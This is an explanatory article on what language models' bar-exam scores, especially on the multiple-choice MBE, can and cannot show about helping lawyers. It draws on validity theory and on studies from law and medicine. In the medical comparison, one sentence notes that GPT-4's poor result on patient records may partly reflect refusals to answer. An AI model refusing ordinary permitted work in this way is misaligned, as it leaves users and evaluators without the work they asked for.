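# Does passing the bar exam's multiple-choice test show that a language model can assist lawyers?

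## The bar exam and the claims made from it

In most US states, law graduates must pass a bar exam before they can practice law. Most states use the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), and half of its score comes from a multiple-choice test, the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE). Since 2023, developers of language models and companies that build legal products on them have cited passing scores as evidence that the models can help with legal work. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word in a document. With further tuning, it can answer questions, summarize files and draft text.

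The best-known case dates from March 14, 2023, when OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. The legal scholars Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito had run that test with two employees of Casetext, a legal software company. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) later published the results for all three parts of the UBE in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. Casetext had a commercial interest in the outcome because it was already selling CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers that ran on GPT-4.

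OpenAI itself inferred little about legal work. It described "human-level performance" on professional and academic tests, and in the same sentence called the model "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios." It also warned of hallucination, which is false or unsupported output presented as fact, such as an invented court case. For high-stakes uses, it suggested adding human review, giving the model extra context, or avoiding such uses altogether.

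Casetext went further, saying in a press release that the implications went "far beyond passing the bar exam." The legal journalist Bob Ambrogi quoted its co-founder Pablo Arredondo, one of the four testers, as saying that GPT-4 "heralds nothing short of a new age in the practice of law." Casetext advertised CoCounsel for jobs that examinees don't do on the MBE, including reviewing documents, checking contracts against a policy, drafting research memos and preparing for depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial).

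Others drew the inference more bluntly. According to Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, the result proved that an AI program can perform "complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans." Fisher Phillips, a law firm that had adopted CoCounsel, announced in the headline of *BREAKING NEWS* (2023) that the tool "proves reliability by passing" the exam. But GPT-4 took the exam, not CoCounsel. Casetext built CoCounsel by joining GPT-4 to its own legal databases and search system, as McGuireWoods (2023), another law firm that took up the product, explained. This is a form of retrieval augmentation, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers. The additions may well have made the product better at legal research than GPT-4 alone, but the exam score doesn't measure whether they did.

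A month later Arredondo was more careful. In an interview, Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), he said that GPT-4 alone was insufficient for professional use by lawyers, though "smart enough" to power professional products, and that the technology "still requires attorney oversight." He also looked ahead to agents, language models set up to plan the steps of a task, carry them out and check the results along the way. Above the Law's *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections of the Uniform Bar Exam* (2023) instead treated the pass as an embarrassment for the bar examiners, who had tied the profession to a test "that a computer can now easily game." Judging whether the score is evidence of the model's ability or of a flaw in the exam requires looking at what the exam contains.

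### The three parts of the exam

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a nonprofit, writes the UBE. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)* (2026), 41 jurisdictions used the exam in 2025 and 46,885 people took it. Examinees write six essays and complete two performance tests on the first day, according to *How Is The Uniform Bar Exam Scored?* by the test-preparation company JD Advising, and answer the 200 questions of the MBE on the second. The MBE counts for 50% of the total score, the essays for 30% and the performance tests for 20%.

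NCBE's *Preparing for the MBE* describes the format of the multiple-choice part. Examinees answer 100 questions in each of two three-hour sessions, which allows 1.8 minutes a question. Only 175 questions are scored. The other 25 are being tried out for future exams, and examinees can't tell which they are. The scored questions cover seven subjects, with 25 questions each: civil procedure, constitutional law, contracts, criminal law and procedure, evidence, real property, and torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). Each question has four options, and the examinee picks the best. Wrong answers are not penalized, so blind guessing should earn about a quarter of the points.

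NCBE converts the number of right answers into a scaled score, which runs from 0 to 200 according to *Multistate Bar Examination*, a guide from Quimbee, another preparation company. The conversion, known as equating, adjusts for differences in difficulty between editions of the test. The essays and performance tests are converted to the same scale, and the two halves add up to a total out of 400. Each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark. NCBE's *UBE Minimum Scores* lists marks from 260 in states such as Alabama and Minnesota to 270 in states such as Texas and Pennsylvania; New York's is 266. Quimbee's *Understanding Scoring on the Multistate Bar Examination* gives students a rule of thumb that answering about 66% of the graded MBE questions correctly is enough to pass if they do reasonably well on the written half. Because only the total matters, a high score on one half can make up for a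 low score on the other. A candidate in New York who scores 160 on the MBE, for example, needs 106 on the written half.

The performance test is the part of the bar exam closest to a lawyer's daily work. The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Performance Test (MPT)* describes 90-minute tasks in which examinees separate relevant from irrelevant facts and analyze statutes and cases. Examinees receive a File and a Library. The File contains the assignment and all the facts of the case, according to Panza Maurer Law Library's *Bar Exam Preparation Materials*. The performance test makes up a fifth of the exam, and a model's MBE score alone does not measure performance on it.

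JD Journal reported that GPT-4's score was high enough for admission to practice in most states. But a passing score alone doesn't make someone a lawyer, because the states also require applicants to complete a legal education and pass a character and fitness review.

### A question in the style of the MBE

The following question imitates the MBE's format and comes from no actual exam.

> A landlord leased a shop to a baker for five years at a monthly rent. The lease placed no limits on transfer. After two years, the baker transferred the entire remaining term to a florist. The florist moved in and paid the rent, but she never promised anyone that she would perform the lease. A year later, the florist transferred the entire remaining term to a tailor, who moved in and paid nothing. The landlord has sued the florist for the rent that fell due after the tailor moved in.
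>
> Is the landlord likely to prevail?
>
> (A) Yes, because a tenant who transfers a lease stays liable for the rent until the term ends.
>
> (B) Yes, because the landlord did not consent to the transfer to the tailor.
>
> (C) No, because the florist made no promise to pay and no longer held the lease.
>
> (D) No, because only the baker, who signed the lease, can owe rent to the landlord.

Each transfer passed on all that was left of the term, so each was an assignment; a sublease would have kept some of the term back. Someone can owe rent under a lease for either of two reasons: she promised to pay it (privity of contract), or she currently holds the leasehold (privity of estate). The florist made no such promise. She owed rent while she held the leasehold, but that obligation ended when she transferred it to the tailor. Neither reason covers the months in dispute, so the answer is C.

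The wrong options take some skill to write. Option A is correct about the baker, who signed the lease and remains bound by his promise, and an examinee who half remembers the rule will apply it to the florist. Option B would matter if the lease had required consent. Option D reaches the right result, but its reason is wrong because the tailor, who holds the leasehold, also owes rent. A person, at least, therefore needs legal knowledge and a short chain of reasoning to get the question right. NCBE (2026) similarly states that the MBE is meant to assess how well an examinee can apply legal principles and reasoning "to analyze given fact patterns."

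### The same dispute in a lawyer's office

The important word there is "given." Suppose the florist brings a lawyer a letter in which the landlord demands the tailor's rent. The legal rule may be the same one that decided the exam question, but almost everything else about the work is different.

| | The exam question | The client's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Complete, relevant and undisputed | Partial, from one side, mixed with things that don't matter |
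| Issue | One, already framed: does she owe this rent? | Unknown at first; there may be a court deadline, a deposit to recover or a claim against the tailor |
| Law | Generally accepted principles | One state's current statutes and cases, plus the terms of this lease |
| Answers | Four candidates, one of them best | A blank page, and perhaps no certain answer |

The difference in the first row can cause the most harm. Option C is right only because the question states that the florist made no promise. A real florist may say the same and be mistaken, because landlords often have an incoming tenant sign a form taking on the lease's obligations, and people forget what they signed. If she signed such a form, she probably owes the money, and a lawyer or model that reasons faultlessly from her account will give her bad advice. Avoiding this mistake requires asking for the papers, which examinees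 never have to do.

NCBE's practice questions show how much exam questions simplify legal work. In NCBE's *MBE Sample Test Questions* (2016), a problem about who owns a piece of land gives the time limit for acquiring title by occupation and states that there are "no other applicable statutes." In practice, a lawyer would have to research whether other statutes apply, and could easily get it wrong. In another sample question, an attorney files an age discrimination suit based on the client's word, then learns of a fact that defeats it. Under one answer option, the attorney is at fault for failing to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. An examinee can understand that duty fully without ever having made such an inquiry.

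The last row matters more for a language model than for a person, because a model has many opportunities to invent a case when it drafts a letter of advice and none when it only selects a multiple-choice answer.

### The NextGen exam

NCBE has begun to replace the UBE with the NextGen UBE, which is somewhat closer to the right-hand column of that table. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people took the new exam when it was first given in July 2026, and that NCBE expects 52 jurisdictions to begin using it by July 2028. The older test is still more common. In July 2026, 44 jurisdictions gave the MBE to 44,472 people.

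NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025) describes a nine-hour exam given over a day and a half. It has 120 standalone multiple-choice questions, worth 49% of the score; six integrated question sets, each based on one fact scenario, worth 21%; and three performance tasks, worth 30%. Some multiple-choice questions now require two right answers out of six. The core subjects now include business associations, and the exam also tests seven skills, among them legal research, client counseling and negotiation. Examinees must know some topics from memory, but the exam may supply the statutes and cases for others, as it does for areas such as family law that examinees need not have studied for the first exams. Each person receives a single score between 500 and 750, with no separate score for the multiple-choice questions. The pass marks listed in NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* range from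 610 to 620.

One published example, in NCBE's *Sample NextGen UBE Integrated Question Sets*, is a lease dispute in which a storm has flooded a tenant's apartment and the property manager refuses to make repairs. The examinee receives notes from the client interview, a clause of the lease and an extract from a landlord-tenant statute. The first question is how the statute applies. The best answer is that the clause is unenforceable, but who must pay for the repairs depends on whether the landlord failed to keep the water out or the tenant caused the problem, which isn't yet known. In later parts, the examinee must identify drawbacks of a settlement offer, given what the client wants and can afford. This is much closer to advising someone than the florist question is, but the interview has already happened and somebody has found the right statute. The examinee also reads that she has confirmed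 there is no law against retaliation by landlords.

In the NextGen exam, the weight of the multiple-choice part falls only from 50 to 49 percent. NCBE's *Preparing for the NextGen UBE* says that many of the early questions will closely resemble MBE questions, to keep scores on the two exams comparable. For now, a model's accuracy on standalone NextGen questions would therefore support much the same claims as its accuracy on the MBE.

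### Five levels of claim

"GPT-4 can pass the bar, so it can help lawyers" runs together several claims that need different evidence. It helps to number them.

1. The model answers bar-style questions at a stated accuracy.
2. The model applies general legal rules to tidy facts.
3. The model helps a lawyer who checks everything it produces.
4. A lawyer can rely on the model for a named task with limited checking.
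5. The model can serve the public without a lawyer.

An MBE score is direct evidence for level 1. Level 2 is an inference from the score, because it covers questions the model hasn't been asked and assumes that the model answers by applying the rules. From level 3 on, the work involves real files and a person who uses the output, so the model's usefulness depends largely on who catches its mistakes. A model that gets one case citation in ten wrong may still be useful at level 3, if checking ten citations takes less time than finding them. At level 4, some of the wrong citations end up in the client's documents, and at level 5 they reach someone who can't tell they are wrong.

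A program doesn't have to reach the levels in order. One that finds the renewal date in a stack of leases might qualify for level 4 on that task even if it fails every question on torts.

The 2023 statements fall at different levels of this scale. OpenAI made a level 1 claim and included a warning. Arredondo's claim in the Stanford interview was level 3, and it was more about products built on GPT-4 than about the model itself. The Fisher Phillips headline's phrase "proves reliability" is a level 4 claim. The Illinois Tech release also makes a level 4 claim if "complex legal tasks" means the work of a law office, but a level 2 claim if it means the tasks on the exam. Katz's remark in that release is the hardest to place. He said such technology could be a "force multiplier" that widens access to legal services, including for people who could never afford a lawyer. Arredondo also hoped for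 wider access and explained how it would happen. He said lawyers who work faster can take on more clients, which is a level 3 claim. If Katz meant that people would consult the model directly, his claim is level 5.

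## How models have scored on bar exams

### GPT-3.5 on a practice exam

GPT-3.5 failed the multiple-choice half of the bar exam (the MBE) a few months before GPT-4 passed the bar exam. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave GPT-3.5 a practice MBE bought from NCBE. The model's best score was 50.3%, twice what guessing would earn but well below the 68% that NCBE reports as the student average.

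The score depended partly on how Bommarito and Katz worded the prompt. They tried seven styles, such as asking for a single letter, for a letter with an explanation, or for a ranking of the answers, and ran 107 sample exams. Asking for the top three answers in order worked best, though they could only guess why. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made almost no difference, and training the model further on 200 simulated questions lowered its score. They chose the best prompt using the same questions that produced the headline score of 50.3%, so that score is probably a little too high. In their later paper on GPT-4, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues recommended a range of 42% to 46% as the fairer comparison.

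GPT-3.5 ranked the right answer first or second on 71% of the questions. Bommarito and Katz inferred that confusing wording, more than missing knowledge, might explain its errors. But when its first choice was wrong, as it was on about half of the questions, its second choice was right about 42% of the time, only about nine percentage points better than picking at random from the three remaining answers.

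Scores also varied by subject, from 63% in evidence, where students average 65%, to 35% in criminal law, where students average 71%. Still, the two researchers had expected much lower scores, and they predicted that a model might pass within 18 months, which one did after about three months.

### GPT-4 on all three parts

Katz, Bommarito and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a newer NCBE practice exam, made up of 200 questions from past tests. They ran each combination of prompt and settings three times and averaged the results. GPT-4 answered 75.7% correctly, compared with 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT and the same student average of 68%. They also asked OpenAI to check GPT-4's training data for test questions or answers, a problem known as contamination, and OpenAI found none of the questions.

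GPT-4 beat the student average in five of the seven subjects. It led by wide margins in contracts (88.1% against 70%) and evidence (85.2% against 65%) but trailed in constitutional law and torts. Each subject had fewer than 30 questions, so the small gaps mean little. GPT-4's six-point deficit in torts, for example, amounts to fewer than two questions.

The written half is harder to interpret. The team took six essay questions and two performance tests from the July 2022 exam. They gave GPT-4 one subquestion at a time, because that produced more detailed answers, and lightly reworded the essay subquestions into complete sentences. Two of the paper's authors, a tenured law professor and a practicing attorney, graded the answers together. They compared these with sample answers by real examinees, which state bars publish as "good" but not necessarily perfect. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on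 both the essays and the performance tests, and most jurisdictions treat 4 as a pass.

As a check, Katz and colleagues showed some of the answers to other people, who graded them at least as highly as they had. They called these answers "blinded samples" in the March 2023 draft and "selected samples" in the final version. They acknowledged that they could not reproduce NCBE's grading process.

GPT-4's published total of 297 combines 157 points for the MBE with a rough estimate of 140 for the written half. The estimate converts grades of 4.2 out of 6 directly into 70% of the available points, or 84 of 120 for the essays and 56 of 80 for the performance tests. Real bar examiners instead scale the written half to the MBE, so the points for a given essay depend on how other examinees did.

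GPT-4 almost certainly passed, even if the graders scored its written answers far too generously. It scored 157 on the MBE, so it needed only 113 on the written half to reach a pass mark of 270.

Some of GPT-4's written answers were good. Katz and colleagues had expected it to struggle on the performance tests, where examinees must set aside the law they know and use only the materials supplied, but it mostly kept to those materials. In one task, it correctly worked out that a court could annul a marriage but had no power over the couple's property in another state, a distinction that ChatGPT missed. On the essays, GPT-4 miscalculated how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and gave a wrong answer about federal jurisdiction. Katz and colleagues noted that law students make these mistakes too, but a client would still have received wrong advice.

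### The 90th percentile

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers has proved less well supported than the claim that it passed. Martínez (2024) tried to trace the figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. OpenAI's technical report gives no source for it, and NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the UBE. The best lead was a footnote in the March 2023 draft, where Katz and colleagues reported using a percentile chart "generally available online." The most prominent such charts come from Illinois, which released them until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

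People who take the exam in February are a poor comparison group for GPT-4 because most of them failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people retook the exam and 284 took it for the first time. The median score on the Illinois charts, converted to the UBE scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with three other groups.

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | MBE | Written half |
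|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come straight from an Illinois chart. No such chart exists for the last two groups, so Martínez estimated their scores by assuming that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. NCBE gives the average MBE score of first-time takers as 143.8. Since examiners scale the written half to match the MBE, he used the same average for both halves, or 287.6 in total. He then needed the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. He worked it out from New York's pass mark and pass rate for first-time takers:

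standard deviation = (pass mark − average) ÷ z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the pass mark, calculated from the share of people who fail. His published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. OpenAI reported a score of 298 for GPT-4, one point above the published total. That is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of people score lower.

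To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. On his curve that is about 31% of first-time takers. Another 31% score between 270 and 298, and these make up 45% of the 69% who remain. (The abstract gives the 48th percentile, but his results section and this calculation both give the 45th.)

The 15th percentile for the written half is the most striking number in the table and also the least reliable. For each half, Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on it, which assumes that nobody could pass with less. But someone with 145 on the MBE and 130 on the written half has 275 points and passes in most states. Martínez called the assumption implausible and expected the errors to cancel out on average across the two halves. On the written half, however, excluding such people can only lower GPT-4's percentile, because its score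 of 140 is higher than theirs. If the 140 is right, GPT-4's true rank among people who passed was probably somewhat higher.

GPT-4's score on the written half may not be accurate. Martínez listed several ways in which the grading differed from official practice. Official graders follow detailed guidelines for each question, while Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers that had no published scores. Official graders also train, and they first grade 30 essays without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they apply the same standard. Martínez calculated that if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer on the written half, its written percentile among first-time takers would fall from the 42nd to the 24th.

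Martínez was, by contrast, able to reproduce the MBE score. He repeated the test 50 times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. He then tried two new prompts. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when the prompt simply asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included several worked examples. The choice of prompt therefore also changes GPT-4's percentile on the MBE. Martínez estimates that, among people who passed, the lower score is at the 48th percentile and the higher score is at the 82nd.

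Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism when Martínez first posted a draft. In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they defended the 90th percentile as conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. They also promised to clear up confusion in the final version of their paper. Tech Brew (2024) reported that OpenAI declined to comment on the findings.

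Neither reason Reuters reported addresses the problem of repeat takers. The July chart that Martínez used dates from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic, and it still puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile. His estimate is the better measure of how GPT-4 compared with typical examinees. But the percentile matters less than the argument about it suggests because, as Martínez pointed out, bar examinees have little reason to aim for more than a pass. A high rank on this exam therefore means less than on one where top scores help people get into good schools.

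GPT-4 ranked much lower on the written half than on the MBE, whichever group Martínez compared it with. This gap matters more than the choice of group because the written half is closer to what lawyers do.

### Written exams in Poland and Brazil

An experiment in Poland avoided one weakness of the GPT-4 study by having official examiners grade the written answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the exam that selects members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam is more specialized than a bar exam, and candidates must already have passed a professional legal exam and have at least five years of relevant experience.

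The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions, most with three options, and a written part in which candidates have two hours to draft a judgment in a fictional case. The researchers skipped the interview that completes the real selection process. The models took the 2025 exam after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits, and the researchers did not see the questions in advance. Unlike the human candidates, the models had a retrieval system that searched Polish legislation and earlier rulings.

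| Model | Multiple choice | Written judgment (pass mark 50 of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 |

Claude's 40% mostly reflects a technical problem. The researchers could call the model only so often, so it answered just 30 questions in time and got 20 of them right. GPT-4.1 and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, were two questions apart on the multiple-choice test, yet GPT-4.1 received more than four times as many points for its judgment. Based on their multiple-choice scores alone, the two would have seemed about equally good.

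All three models failed the written part, and the examiners would have disqualified every judgment for fundamental errors, whatever its total score. None of the models earned any points for its use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 named the wrong kind of judging panel, relied on rulings that had little to do with the dispute, and discussed a legal problem that wasn't in the case. Its text still looked professional enough to impress the examiners until they read it closely.

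Karp and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, grade the three judgments, using the official criteria and a correct analysis of the case. It gave them between 85 and 90 points, including 85 for Bielik's, which the examiners had given 8. This helps explain why multiple-choice scores are so popular as evidence. A computer can grade them reliably, but grading written legal work reliably still required an expert, at least with the models of that time.

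The Polish result rests on one case and one attempt per model. The examiners graded the models' work separately from the human candidates' papers, so they presumably knew that models had written it. The models are also well behind those of late 2026. The experiment is good evidence that a model can do well at one of the two skills and poorly at the other, but weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

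Brazil's bar exam has a similar structure, with 80 multiple-choice questions followed by a second stage in which candidates draft a court petition and answer open questions. In their review of earlier research, Karp and colleagues report that models passed the first stage but did much worse on the second, where legal specialists found their work incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient. Karp and colleagues give no scores, so the size of the gap is unclear, but the Polish results and Martínez's percentiles show a gap in the same direction.

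### MBE scores in 2026

Multiple-choice scores have kept rising, though not with every new model. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) reports 75.0% for GPT-4o, almost the same as GPT-4's result, but GPT-4o answered NCBE's sample questions rather than the exam GPT-4 had taken. A better comparison comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools and has begun to train its own models. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on the same 608 MBE questions and had them reason step by step before answering. The table shows nine of them, and its last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

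| Model | Accuracy | Questions missed | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9% | 25 | ±1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.7% | 32 | ±1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 39 | ±1.9 |
| Thomson 1.0-Large | 90.8% | 56 | ±2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.3% | 59 | ±2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.8% | 68 | ±2.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 86.8% | 80 | ±2.7 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 80.1% | 121 | ±3.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% | 138 | ±3.3 |

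Haiku 4.5, a small and comparatively cheap model, came last, but it still scored slightly higher than GPT-4 did in its widely reported 2023 result. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, and contamination may account for part of the rise. Even so, scores that once distinguished GPT-4 from other models are now common.

At the top of the table, the differences are too small to rank the models. Suppose the 608 questions are a random sample of all the questions that the MBE might ask. A model with true accuracy p will then score somewhat above or below p by luck, depending on which questions came up. The typical size of that error, the standard error, is

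√(p × (1 − p) ÷ 608)

The standard error is 0.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8² + 0.9²), or 1.2 points. The observed difference is also 1.2 points, or seven questions. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in three. Even Gemini's 2.3-point lead over GPT-5.4 falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level. Its 5.6-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is too large to attribute to chance.

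The errors aren't independent, because all the models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise and could in principle separate the top two. Gemini made 25 mistakes and Opus made 32, so the difference would reach the 95% standard only if Opus also missed at least 24 of the 25 questions Gemini missed. The totals alone aren't enough to determine how much the mistakes overlap.

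None of this casts doubt on the basic level 1 claim. Today's leading models answer more than nine in ten MBE questions correctly, far above the average for law graduates. But the test is close to saturation, the point at which most models score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them. A newer model could answer at most 25 more questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues write that small score differences on saturated tests "stop being meaningful signal," which is one of their reasons for building private tests from legal work. Such tests can also reverse the ranking. In the same set of results, Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of the seven large models on a benchmark of legal tasks for AI agents.

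## What a test score can and cannot support

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a test score, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The MBE may work well for keeping unprepared graduates out of the profession but poorly for choosing software to assist lawyers.

Michael Kane, a measurement theorist who was NCBE's director of research for eight years, offers one method for examining how a test score is used. He treats the path from a score to a decision as a chain of inferences, each with its own assumptions, and looks for the weak ones. In an article on bar exams, Kane (2009) wrote that a single questionable inference makes the whole interpretation questionable. He advised keeping claims about scores modest because ambitious claims need more evidence.

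### Four steps from a score to a decision

The four steps in Kane's chain are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and a decision. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for medical educators, explains each step and recommends collecting evidence on the most doubtful assumption. The table applies the steps to the argument "this model scored 95% on the MBE, so it can assist lawyers."

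| Step | Conclusion | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model got 95% of these questions right | The answer key is correct, and the testers recorded the model's answers accurately |
| Generalization | It would get about 95% of other MBE questions right | The questions are a large and fair sample, and the model had not seen them in training |
| Extrapolation | It can do useful legal work | The work depends on the skill that produced the answers, and the model has whatever other skills the work needs |
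| Decision | Lawyers should use it | The help is worth more than the cost of checking it and of the mistakes that checking misses |

Multiple-choice tests are usually easy to score, but the score depends on the prompt as well as the model, as Martínez's results for GPT-4 showed. A score of 95% therefore means little unless the testers also report how they prompted the model.

A model that gets 190 of 200 questions right has a true accuracy of roughly 92% to 98% on similar questions, if the 200 are a random sample and the model hasn't memorized any of them. The MBE also gives people consistent scores from one set of questions to another. Kane put this consistency, called reliability, at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high. But reliability depends on how large the measurement error is relative to the differences among test takers. Law graduates' scores vary widely, while the best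 models score within a few points of each other, so the same exam ranks those models much less dependably. A reliable test also isn't necessarily valid, which Kane illustrates with a stopped watch that is very consistent but usually wrong.

The extrapolation step goes from performance on the exam to work outside it. Correct answers about complete and undisputed facts, however many, don't show that a model would ask the florist what she signed. The exam also doesn't cover everything a human lawyer needs. Kane pointed out that it leaves out honesty, conscientiousness and skill in dealing with people, and that law schools are better placed to judge long pieces of work. States can accept these gaps because they also require a law degree and a character review, but a model with only an MBE score has been through neither.

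Even a sound extrapolation would not settle the decision. Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time on the legal points in a research memo, that a memo rests on ten such points, and that the errors are independent. The chance that the whole memo is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That might be good enough for a level 3 claim, but not for a level 4 one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's account to machine learning, likewise treats the decision as a separate inference, tied to a particular purpose. To make that decision, a law firm needs to know how a product performs on the firm's own kind of work and how much harm its mistakes would do. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *There is no free benchmark*, found little information about the performance and risks of even the most widely marketed legal AI tools.

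### Construct validity

Extrapolating from an MBE score to legal work would be easier to defend if the test measured legal reasoning and legal work required the same ability. But nobody can observe legal reasoning directly. Psychologists call such a quality a construct and infer it from behavior. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its users have in mind.

The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, because failure would upset ambitious students too.

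More data can separate the two explanations. In the example, test scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). Psychologists now call such correlations with other measures of the same construct convergent evidence. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career goals, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. This lack of correlation with measures of different constructs is called discriminant evidence.

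The same checks would work for models' MBE scores. If the exam measures an ability that lawyers use, models with higher scores should also write better research memos and find more of the problems in a contract. The scores should correlate less with performance on, say, arithmetic puzzles. Researchers can measure some of these correlations with benchmarks built from legal tasks.

With models, though, convergent evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed the results of many models on a public leaderboard and found that the standard statistical method for extracting an underlying ability from such scores mostly recovers model size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so MBE scores and contract review performance could correlate across models without depending on a shared legal skill. A developer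 might then raise a small model's MBE score by training it on exam questions without improving its contract review, and a buyer who relied on the correlation would not know that the model was still poor at that work.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers have tested the extrapolation step directly. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exams. They matched each question with ten real patient records in which a doctor's plan included the drug or diagnosis that answered the question. They then compared how seven models did on the questions and on the records.

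GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the patient cases. Llama 3, a model from Meta, got 54% of the questions and 48% of the cases, the best result on the cases. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two sets of published results was about zero. Answering a particular question correctly also did little to predict success on the matching cases. When GPT-4 had the exam question right, it got 29% of the matching cases right, one point above its overall rate. For the other six models, the gain was between 3 and 14 points.

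The experiment has weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the patient records, so its 28% may partly reflect a refusal to answer. Without GPT-4, the correlation rises to about 0.2, which is still weak. Alaa and colleagues acknowledged that two cases that share a drug may have little else in common. All seven models are also now old. The result is good evidence that extrapolation from a licensing exam can fail badly, but it can't be used to estimate how badly it fails in law or with current models.

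Checks like this are uncommon. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though a mere suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2% took material from human exams or other existing sources. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well.

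Reusing a human exam to test a language model can mislead. The AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers. Similarly, MBE question writers include only questions that have one best answer under settled law. A model could get nearly all of them right and still be bad at recognizing when the law is unsettled.

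By the standards of that review, the MBE is an unusually well-made test. NCBE defines what the test covers, tries out questions before counting them toward scores and publishes the test's reliability, but it designed the test for law graduates rather than language models.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil that exam scores were "the wrong answer to the wrong question." Some of the arguments in their article, *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, have held up better than others.

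Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy programming problems that a competition website had published before September 5, 2021, but none of those they tried from after September 12. GPT-4's training data ended that month, so it had probably memorized solutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticized how OpenAI checked for contamination, meaning test questions that appear in the training data. OpenAI searched for three random 50-character snippets of each question, which would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed.

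This is strong evidence about programming problems but weak evidence about the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for the bar exam in a footnote because they thought the testers had probably written new questions. But the multiple-choice questions came from past tests. If OpenAI searched for those questions in the same way, it could have missed reworded copies.

They also argue that even if no question leaked, training on old bar exam questions can raise a model's score on new ones without making the model much more useful, because any two exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a practicing lawyer's tasks. Law graduates also drill on old questions, but they do so after three years of law school.

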